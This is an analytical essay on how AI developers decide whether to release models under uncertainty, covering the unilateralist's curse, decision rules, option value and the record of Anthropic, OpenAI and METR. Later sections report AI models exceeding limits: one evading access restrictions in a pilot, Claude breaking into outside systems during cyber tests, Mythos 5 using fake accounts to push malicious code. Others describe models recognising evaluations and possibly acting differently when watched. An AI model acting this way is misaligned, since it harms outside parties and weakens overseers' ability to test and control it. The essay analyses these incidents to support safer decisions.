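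Real developers share methods, staff and published research, so their errors are correlated. If all five made the same error, the chance of a wrongful release would fall back to 16%. But all five would then release together, and no differing estimate would alert them to the error.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that AI development may be subject to the curse, with the least cautious actor determining the outcome. That actor might be careless or selfish, whereas the actor in the original model is only mistaken. Tan also calls the saviour premium by this name, but it is a different mechanism, because a developer that really is safer than its rival has the incentive too.

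Bostrom and colleagues also assume that a step has the same value whoever takes it. A developer that says "better us than others" denies this, so the curse does not directly refute its argument. But the developer still has to estimate how much safer it is than its rivals, and among several developers, the one that gives itself the highest estimate has probably overestimated its advantage.

### Deferring to the group

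Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" to counter the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, each should become less willing to do so, by just enough to stop the group from acting too often. Developers could start by sharing their evidence, but they might still disagree afterwards, and some evidence might be dangerous to share.

A developer could also correct its own estimate without consulting anyone, by asking what the release would be worth if every other developer had judged it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues give an example where good and bad initiatives are equally likely and the estimates are fairly noisy. Each member of a group of four should then act only if its estimate is above 1, whereas a lone decision-maker could act on any estimate above 0. If the release is truly worth −1, the higher threshold cuts the chance that at least one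 of the four goes ahead from about 50% to 9%.

The developer could also keep its opinion but let the group decide, by obeying a law, holding a vote or imagining how a vote would go. In the example with five developers, a majority would wrongly approve the release 3% of the time, whereas at least one developer would wrongly release 58% of the time if each acted alone. Scientists did something similar in 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which involves splicing genes from different organisms. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for the work.

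The result depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who could have acquired the ability but thought doing so was a bad idea. This is a serious problem for AI, because people who think frontier systems are too dangerous to build are unlikely to found companies that build them. A vote among developers would therefore favour the optimists. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone affected, which would partly answer Coxon's complaint about decisions made on a private company's Slack. A wider vote might also help answer the objection that their principle would have silenced people like Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most of his colleagues would presumably have voted against it.

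How employees would vote also depends on whether they are asked about their own company or the whole field. The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing the whole field, and noted the pressure on each company "not to unilaterally slow". Many of the employees who signed it might well vote for a joint slowdown but against their own company stopping alone.

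In the model, the outcome depends only on whether at least one developer releases. If a rival is certain to release a similar system, a second release adds neither harm nor benefit, so the objection that deferring would be pointless does not give a developer a reason to release. To have a public-spirited reason for going first, the developer must claim that its own release would be better than the rival's, and defend that claim about its own care.

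Deference also fails if one member refuses to take part. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations, each able to carry out a project that would change the world's climate. Four agree to abide by a vote, and the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. They think there is a case for denying the fifth nation a vote, but this would not stop it. Likewise, deference among four AI developers would not stop a fifth that refused to defer.

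The curse can also prevent good agreements. Suppose a joint pause would be worth +1 and needs all five developers to agree. If their estimates err as before, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly refuse.

A developer's estimate that rivals will overtake it can be badly wrong. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an enormously powerful chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought it likely that the Germans were working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Among several AI developers, the one that most overestimates its rivals' progress is likely to be the first to abandon restraint.

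Expecting to be overtaken can also be a reason to delay release for a while. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, describes how Anthropic delayed the general release of Mythos partly so that defenders could prepare before less responsible groups had equivalent models. The unilateralist's curse is not an objection to this decision, even though Anthropic made it alone, because one developer's delay does not release a dangerous system or prevent anyone else from acting.

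## Deploying, waiting or testing when control is uncertain

A developer that leaves its rivals aside still has to decide what to do about a risk it can't pin down. Suppose its researchers have argued about a finished model for weeks, and all they can honestly agree on is that the chance of losing control of it lies somewhere between 1% and 20%. Suppose also that the model is worth +100 to the world if people can control it and −3,000 if they cannot. (The numbers are illustrative and the units arbitrary.) If *p* is the chance that the model is uncontrollable, deploying it has an expected value of

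100(1 − *p*) − 3,000*p* = 100 − 3,100*p*.

This is 69 if *p* is 1% and −520 if *p* is 20%. It reaches zero when *p* is about 3.2%, well inside the range, so the researchers' agreement doesn't settle whether to deploy.

### Choosing with a range instead of a number

The usual theory of rational choice is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A developer that follows this theory has to choose a single probability. It will deploy if it chooses 2% and hold back if it chooses 5%, though its evidence doesn't favour either figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), which sets out the main alternatives to the theory, gives the example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any precise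 probability you gave for the next item being toothpaste would be a guess.

The result also depends on how bad losing control would be. If it were worth −30,000, the break-even risk would fall to about 0.3%, and the developer would hold back anywhere in its range. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum post, finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

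Under maximin, the developer ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −3,000 if it deploys and 0 if it doesn't, so it doesn't deploy. It would make the same choice if the risk were one in a billion, which is the usual objection to maximin. The rule also has odd implications when a rival might release an uncontrollable system anyway. The worst outcome is then −3,000 whether or not the developer deploys, so maximin no longer favours not deploying. It even counts against paying for a safety test, because the cost of the test would make the worst outcome lower than −3,000.

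Precaution is a looser idea. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, so the developer would have to bring the top of its range down from 20% to some agreed level before deploying. Tan cites economists, including Martin Weitzman, who support aggressive precaution when uncertainty about a catastrophe is deep, because ordinary expected-value calculations fail under such uncertainty.

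Critics of precaution reply that holding back is also dangerous. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligent medicine would raise this to 1,400. Launching superintelligence now would then increase life expectancy, compared with never launching it, if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, where *x* is the risk that it kills everyone. That holds for any risk below about 97%. If people would gain only 20 years, the limit is 33%, which is still above the developer's 20%.

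Bostrom deliberately counts only people already alive, so in this calculation extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone now living. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept far less risk. The calculation also compares only launching now with never launching. A developer can instead wait, and Bostrom's more detailed models often favour some delay.

Decision theorists speak of ambiguity when the evidence supports a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Ellsberg's standard example is an urn in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think fewer than a third are black. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think more than a third are black. A preference for known odds explains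 both choices, while no single probability can.

One rule for such cases is to judge each option by its lowest expected value across the range. For deploying, that value is −520, so the developer would not deploy. Unlike maximin, this rule would let it deploy if the top of its range fell below 3.2%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the rule seems too pessimistic and describes softer versions. One uses a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values, and the developer would deploy only if it gave the highest at least 88% of the weight. Another averages the expected value under the developer's best estimate with the lowest expected value, weighted by its confidence in that estimate. If its best estimate were 2%, the developer would need to be about 93% confident in it to deploy.

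These rules give a lot of power to whoever sets the ends of the range. A developer that wants to release a model has a motive to lower the top end, and an anxious critic can always raise it. The philosopher Adam Elga has a more technical objection. Suppose one bet loses you $10 if some claim is true and wins you $15 if it is false, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees you $5. But if you think the claim's probability could be anything from 10% to 80%, each bet has a negative expected value somewhere in that range, so a cautious person offered them one at a time may refuse both and miss the sure $5. Chandler replies that Elga's standard of rationality is too strict, and that at least one version of the theory, though not every version, meets a slightly weaker standard. The objection matters less for a developer than for a gambler, since avoiding a catastrophe is worth missing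 an occasional sure gain.

### What waiting is worth

The calculations so far assume that the developer makes a final decision today. Economists have worked out the value of being able to decide later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, studied projects that permanently destroy a natural environment. A government that leaves a valley alone now can still build a dam there later, when it will know more about what the dam and the valley are worth. It loses that choice if it builds now.

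Fisher (1997) sets out the mathematics of option value in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Let *A* be the future value of developing the land and *B* the future value of preserving it, both uncertain today. A planner who must settle the future choice now can get the higher of the two expected values, max(E[*A*], E[*B*]). A planner who can choose after learning the true values gets the expected value of whichever is higher, E[max(*A*, *B*)]. The second amount is never lower, and it is higher whenever the new information might change the choice. The difference is the option value. Even a planner who doesn't mind risk should take it into account. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, ignored it by replacing the uncertain benefits with their averages.

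Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives a business example. A factory costs $800 and will make one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, but next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building today yields a net value of $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386. A firm that builds today gives up the option to wait, which is worth $86 more. Pindyck and Avinash Dixit developed the idea in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*.

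Fisher argued that the environmental and business versions are equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them more carefully. The environmental version measures the gain from learning if you wait, while the business version measures the net gain from waiting. In the widget example, waiting a year without learning would be worth about $273, and learning adds $114. The delay costs $27, so the net gain from waiting is the $86, after rounding. A developer also has to subtract the loss from delay, because delaying a good model delays its benefits.

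Waiting has option value only if the choice is hard to reverse and the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, so a release isn't always irreversible. But nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are public, or undo everything an uncontrolled system does before somebody stops it. Releases also vary in size, whereas the 1974 results covered all-or-nothing choices and some simple partial ones. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, conclude that the case for keeping options open holds widely for partial commitments too, and that the exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

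Competition can reduce the value of waiting. Pindyck gives the example of a market with room for only one firm, where a competitor is about to enter. Tan thinks the race to AGI is an extreme case of this. But Tan also discusses earlier work by Helen Weeds, who found that enough uncertainty can make firms hold back even when the winner takes everything. She compares them to marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint.

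### A worked example with a test and a rival

Suppose the developer settles on a 5% chance that its model is uncontrollable. Deploying now is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 3,000 = −55.

Not deploying at all is worth 0, so without a rival the developer should shelve the model rather than release it untested.

Now suppose that a test costs 10, catches 80% of uncontrollable systems and wrongly rejects 10% of controllable ones. The developer will deploy only if the model passes:

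- The model is controllable and passes 85.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.9), which contributes +85.5.
- The model is uncontrollable but passes 1% of the time (0.05 × 0.2), which contributes −30.
- The test costs 10 whatever the result.

The total is +45.5, nearly half of the 95 that a free and perfect test would be worth to the developer.

The complication is that a rival may deploy an untested system during the test. Call the probability of this *h*, and assume that the developer could prevent it by deploying first. If the rival's system is just as risky, its release is also worth −55, on the assumption that a rival's success is as good for the world as the developer's own. Testing first is then worth

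−10 + (1 − *h*) × 55.5 + *h* × (−55) = 45.5 − 110.5*h*.

This falls to −55, the value of deploying now, when *h* is 100.5/110.5, or about 91%. Until then, waiting is better.

If the rival's system is twice as likely to be uncontrollable, its release is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 3,000, or −210. Testing first is then worth 45.5 − 265.5*h*, and the threshold falls to 100.5/265.5, or about 38%. If the rival had a steady 5% chance of deploying each month, *h* would reach 38% after about nine months and 91% after nearly four years. The developer would have time for a three-month test under either threshold.

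How long the developer can wait therefore depends heavily on how careless it thinks its rival is, and it has an interest in exaggerating that carelessness. A selfish developer would also give up on testing sooner. If it saw no value in a rival's success, the threshold for an equally risky rival would fall from 91% to 49%.

The case for deploying untested depends mostly on the assumption that deploying first stops the rival, and releases so far haven't had that effect. If the rival is equally likely to deploy whether the developer tests first or deploys untested, and the two systems' benefits and harms simply add up, the rival's effect cancels out of the comparison. Testing then beats deploying untested by 100.5, however likely the rival is to deploy.

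The test also helps a developer that can't narrow its range to a single number. With no rival, testing first is worth 80 − 690*p*, which gives the following values.

| Option | If *p* is 1% | If *p* is 5% | If *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy untested | 69 | −55 | −520 |
| Test, and deploy if the model passes | 73.1 | 45.5 | −58 |
| Do not deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testing is better than deploying untested at every value of *p* from 1% to 20%, so the developer can rule out an untested release without settling the argument about *p*. It must still choose between testing and shelving the model, because shelving is better once *p* exceeds about 11.6%. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed keeping only the options that are best under at least one probability in the range, then preferring the one that best keeps the others open. This favours testing, since the developer can still shelve the model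 afterwards.

The more cautious rule judges an option by its lowest expected value. It rules out release even after a passed test, because the lowest expected value is −58. If the test caught 90% of uncontrollable systems instead of 80%, that value would rise to +2. Improving the test may therefore be a better use of this developer's time than arguing about the probability.

### When deployment is the test

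The iterative deployment that Altman defends combines testing and deployment, which the example treats as separate steps. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden jump, so developers would have had to practice by treating weaker systems with exaggerated caution. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems and tries to make each one safe by learning from the one before, an approach in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

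If OpenAI is right, withholding a model has little option value, because its developer learns too little by waiting. A pilot is a middle course. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of firms adopting AI, models a choice between deploying, waiting and running a pilot, which has a limited cost and lets the firm learn while keeping the right to abandon the project. According to the study, which draws on earlier research, a staged decision counts as an option only if the possible loss is bounded and the firm still has a meaningful choice at the end.

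OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a pilot. The company gave some staff access to a model that could work alone for long periods, and they saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. This is good evidence that limited use can reveal failures that tests miss. It is weaker evidence for a general release, since OpenAI could fix the problems easily because so few people were using the model. In one of the failures, the model got around restrictions on its access to outside systems, so OpenAI had less control over the size of its pilot than it had intended.

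Even a pilot can be too dangerous, because some harm can't be undone. If a model in the worked example had a 5% chance of being uncontrollable, and an uncontrollable model had a 10% chance of doing its full damage during a pilot, the pilot's expected loss would be 15, which is more than the cost of the laboratory test.

Learning by deployment also fails if a system behaves differently when watched. A model with bad aims might recognise a test, or a small and closely monitored release, and behave well until it had more freedom. Its good record would then be weak evidence of how it would behave later. In the example, testing is worth more than shelving the model only if the test catches at least half of the uncontrollable systems. If so many of them hid their aims that the test caught only 20%, testing and then deploying would be worth −44.5, hardly better than deploying untested. More deployment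 of the same kind wouldn't solve this, though methods that inspect a model's internal workings might.

OpenAI accepts some of these limits. It writes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that a model's risks may one day be unacceptable even relative to its benefits. It might then confine the model to secure settings or trusted users, or release technologies the AI developed instead of the AI itself. These precautions are sensible, but they show that the case for iterative deployment depends on each new system being much like the last. A developer that doesn't know whether it can control its next system can't simply assume this similarity.

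### What would you do with the extra time?

Waiting is useful only if the developer learns something in the meantime, and Amodei gives this as his reason for opposing a slowdown in 2023. The question then, he writes, was always "what would you do with the extra time?" Models could not yet act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or of serious cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By September 2026 he thought models had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, so he now thinks an extra year or two would be worth having.

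This is a reasonable argument about when research is most productive, but a developer could repeat it indefinitely. If researchers can learn more from today's models than from those of 2023, they will probably learn even more from next year's, so there is always a reason to postpone slowing down. Amodei avoids this problem because he wants the extra time before models reach critical levels of capability, though nobody knows exactly where those levels are. His 2023 argument also considered only what alignment researchers would do with the time. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo said that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it brings. Governments could have started writing laws and training inspectors in 2023 without a more capable model to study. Amodei now mentions time for public deliberation as another benefit of pacing.

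Nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much depends on that figure. He models a regulator that promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below roughly 1% a month, and to delay no advance in capability by more than 12 months because a longer delay might let a rival overtake. The scenario, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, runs from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe.

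Without further safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Gan's central estimate is that each halving would take 2.9 months if the developer used all its computing power for safety. That comes to about 17 months, and the deadline allows 30. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as he estimates. In practice it would have to be more productive, because the developer also needs computing power to build the models.

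In the plan Gan studies most closely, the developer does only safety research at first, then follows its original schedule after a delay. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a one-year delay lets it follow that schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for the developer to keep both promises under this plan, the risk falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they are not forecasts. But they support Gan's comment that Amodei has given a reason for optimism but not a number that a regulator can rely on.

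In Bostrom's model, the longest delays make sense when safety research is fairly slow. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, waiting gains little while people go on dying of other causes. But if the initial risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

He also thinks the most useful time to pause is after a developer has built AGI but before it deploys the system widely, because researchers can then study the actual system. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months and slower progress after that, so a pause of months or a few years is often best. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks the developer should launch early if the system keeps passing its tests and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix the length of the pause in advance. In his model, a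 system with a 20% risk of catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, so the tests are better at identifying very dangerous systems than at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one.

Bostrom's advice assumes that a finished system is fairly safe until its developer launches it. Gan treats training a stronger model and running it as separate dangers. If a developer can lose control of a system while training it or using it internally, hurrying to build it makes much of the danger arrive sooner. A developer with that worry should spend more of its extra time before building the system, even though it would learn less from each month of research.

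## How uncertainty has entered actual release decisions

In May 2025 Anthropic did not know whether its finished model, Claude Opus 4, could seriously help somebody make a biological weapon. Two months later OpenAI had the same doubt about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. Each company assumed for the time being that its model was dangerous, added safeguards and released it without waiting to learn more.

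### Treating a doubtful model as dangerous

Anthropic's scaling policy required models with certain dangerous capabilities to have a set of protections called ASL-3. As Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains, these make a model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's previous model, had not needed them, but the company began preparing them because it expected a later model might. It then released Claude Opus 4 with the protections as a "precautionary and provisional action", before it had determined whether the model had the capabilities that required them.

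A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes that wording and asks how a model that has reached the threshold differs from one treated as if it had. The safeguards are the same, so users would notice no difference, but the burden of proof changes. Anthropic could apply the safeguards without showing that Opus 4 was dangerous, but it could have left them off only after showing that the model was safe.

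The protections cost money to run and hinder some legitimate biologists, but they don't seem to have delayed the model, because Anthropic had started early. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers, automatic filters meant to block help with biological weapons, did not run on about 133 million conversations with contractors. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic had not noticed this, and that its rating of the danger from already known chemical and biological weapons worsened once it disclosed the gap.

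OpenAI's rule was similar. Its scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires extra safeguards for a model with "High" biological capability, meaning the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI writes in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". The safeguards included refusing suspicious prompts and sending potentially unsafe requests to experts for review. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without them. OpenAI repeated the system card's explanation almost word for word when it released GPT-5 later that year.

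Both companies' doubts concerned what users might do with a model, not whether anyone could control it. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* points out that OpenAI's card had nothing on misalignment, even though the agent could visit websites and run code. The post also complains that OpenAI did not state whether its "High" security controls were in place, and that outsiders could hardly have checked such a claim.

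### The delay to Mythos

Keeping Mythos from general access until June 2026 cost Anthropic far more. Anthropic held it back more because of a capability it had discovered than because of doubt. Mythos Preview was the first model that could find severe software flaws automatically and in large numbers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic could not know whether attackers with such a model would exploit the flaws before defenders repaired them.

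Anthropic's findings about control gave it much less reason to wait. In April it judged that the risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview was "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. Its August Risk Report does not include cyberattacks among the main dangers it assesses, an omission that Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds odd. The company therefore seems to have delayed because of its judgement about one specific danger, not because a threshold automatically required it.

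The delay may also be slightly weaker evidence of sincerity than Amodei suggests. Mowshowitz thinks other legitimate considerations, some of them hidden from the public, forced the company to make several of the costly decisions on Amodei's list.

### From "very low" to "low"

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published assessments of whether its models might act against people's interests. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk of a model contributing to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". When the company released Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, it found it hard to judge how well the model could do AI research. According to its *Sabotage Risk Report*, it responded to this uncertainty by promising such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance with its policy would not depend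 on "difficult and subjective assessments".

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers events up to 15 July, has the most elaborate argument so far. It defines the risk from misalignment as the catastrophic harm expected after allowing for safeguards, and divides misalignment into known and unknown kinds. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, appearing in so many situations that tests should reveal it, or context-dependent, appearing in so few that tests could miss it. The risk from each kind is the chance that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

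Nobody can measure most of these quantities, so Anthropic argues for them in words, through eight claims. The table sets them beside Mowshowitz's responses.

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement | Mowshowitz's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely | Probably right for now, though the evidence comes from tests |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | Reasonable, if only catastrophes count |
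| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely | Probably right, but test awareness may weaken the evidence more than Anthropic allows |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low, with less confidence | Probably right, but the arguments are weak |
| 5. Safeguards would limit catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely | Sceptical, especially about a model that escapes |
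| 6. Safeguards would limit catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | Disagrees, since nobody would have noticed the problem |
| 7. Anthropic's list of eight routes to catastrophe is sufficient | Yes | Disagrees, because the real failure may not be on the list |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose | Low | This alone rules out an overall rating below "low" |

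The strength of the overall case depends largely on whether these judgements are independent. Anthropic accepts that if models have strong covert capabilities, many of its other claims fail too. Similarly, the third claim depends on whether the four arguments behind it are independent. They concern earlier models, training experiments, the training of these particular models and Anthropic's alignment tests. None supports more than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" by itself, but Anthropic combines them to reach "very unlikely".

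Combining weak evidence is legitimate if the pieces fail for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and that it passes two checks, each of which catches half of all misaligned models and never fails a good one. If the checks err independently, the chance of misalignment falls to about 6%. If both miss the same models, it falls only to 11%. Several checks could miss the same models if those models can recognise tests.

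Anthropic concluded that its claims still pointed to a very low risk, but it raised the rating to "low" because its overall uncertainty had grown. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) connects the change with recent cybersecurity incidents. The two explanations fit together, because the incidents showed how much Anthropic could fail to notice. Claude could have reached the open internet in about 141,000 cyber test runs, and in three cases it broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic discovered this only in a large review prompted by the trouble at OpenAI.

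That review was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. The company's first search had missed the relevant transcripts. When Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February, it did not know that a version of its newest model had already attacked a real system. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, which is reassuring about past incidents.

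The new rating had no obvious effect on what Anthropic did. Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic said it had no plans to release "Model 2", a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but its staff were already using Model 2 heavily to write software and produce training data. Anthropic itself judges that catastrophic harm from misalignment is more likely to come from internal use of a model than from customers' use. Keeping Model 2 inside the company therefore did not remove the larger part of that risk, though it may have been sensible for other reasons.

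The rating estimates the harm that Anthropic's own models might do, regardless of what rivals' models are like. Anthropic reports this absolute risk separately from the marginal risk, a decision Mowshowitz approves of. Because the absolute risk was rated low, Anthropic did not need to argue that its rivals were just as dangerous. Unlike the rating, the report's risk-benefit judgement depends on a counterfactual. It counts the benefits of Anthropic being a frontier developer, which exist only by comparison with a world in which the company had stayed away from the frontier.

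### When a test can no longer show that a threshold is near

Anthropic's tests of research ability have saturated: models now score so near the top that the tests can't be used to distinguish a better one. The company has to rely on a broader sign of danger, "a doubling of the pace of progress" compared with the pace before AI was helping. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code for Anthropic's products and systems, and research had become significantly faster, but the company did not believe the pace had yet doubled. It admitted it was less confident of this than before.

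The remaining measurements conflict on whether Model 2 was a small step or a large one. On a general capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview.

In 2025 Anthropic could not tell whether Opus 4 had reached a threshold, so it acted as if the model had. In August 2026 similar uncertainty favoured carrying on. Anthropic was less sure than before that AI had not doubled the pace of its research, but it still held that the threshold had not been met. METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, later disputed this judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic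 risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's two findings are compatible, because an early warning should come before the danger does. But they point to a problem with the threshold, because if a company can cross its own threshold without being able to tell, crossing it will not prompt the company to act.

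### METR's reviews, and what METR could see

In October, METR had reviewed the misalignment part of the August report on much narrower terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it removed nothing. METR changed some wording and improved a point of method, but it did not change its conclusions. Mowshowitz summarises the result as METR doubting Anthropic's methodology but agreeing that the risk was low.

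METR had agreed with Anthropic's conclusions before without being fully satisfied by the case for them. In May, METR (2026) accepted that the risk from automated research had been very low in February, but found that the February Risk Report did not contain enough evidence to establish this. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR based its confidence in Opus 4.6 partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. This was reasonable evidence for a reviewer writing in March, but Anthropic could not have used it when deciding whether to release the model, because it could only be gathered after release.

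A reviewer who sees only a company's report can find bad arguments in it but not incidents the company missed. Anthropic discovered the January break-in while gathering transcripts to share with METR, so the prospect of a deeper review was useful before the review began. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October the company went further and gave six METR staff roughly the same access as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks, and no longer held a veto over their published risk analysis.

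METR's better access did not give the public correspondingly more information. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers speed up. METR was allowed to disclose the removal. It also writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Better access does not necessarily settle a question when the people inside the company are uncertain too.

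METR's dependence on the companies is a further limit, which it acknowledges. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and is one of the few sources in which several developers went through the same process. METR gave them the option of leaving the exercise silently and set a fairly high bar for objecting to their redactions, partly because it needs good working relationships with them. Outsiders know still less about xAI. According to Mowshowitz, Musk said some months earlier that the company had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety.

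### Models that recognise tests

In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent test runs, a tester can be 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about 0.3% of similar cases. But suppose the model suspects a test in 960 of those runs and, in the worst case, always behaves well when it does. Then only the other 40 runs are informative, and the tester can be 95% confident only that the model would misbehave in fewer than roughly 7% of cases where it doesn't suspect a test.

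The effect may be much smaller, because a model can suspect a test and act no differently, as Anthropic encourages its models to do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness inside Mythos 5.2 and connected them with a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. That figure is closer to what a decision-maker needs than AISI's 96%, which measures suspicion but not its influence on behavior. But cheema says Anthropic hardly estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic acknowledged that test awareness reduced its confidence, and released the model.

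Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, or give its developer an excuse for bad behaviour. In July, during one of AISI's cyber tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. They therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that it is in a simulation.

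Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they are more aware of being tested. A developer would want to release if better training were the reason and hesitate if it were test awareness, but the test scores are the same either way.

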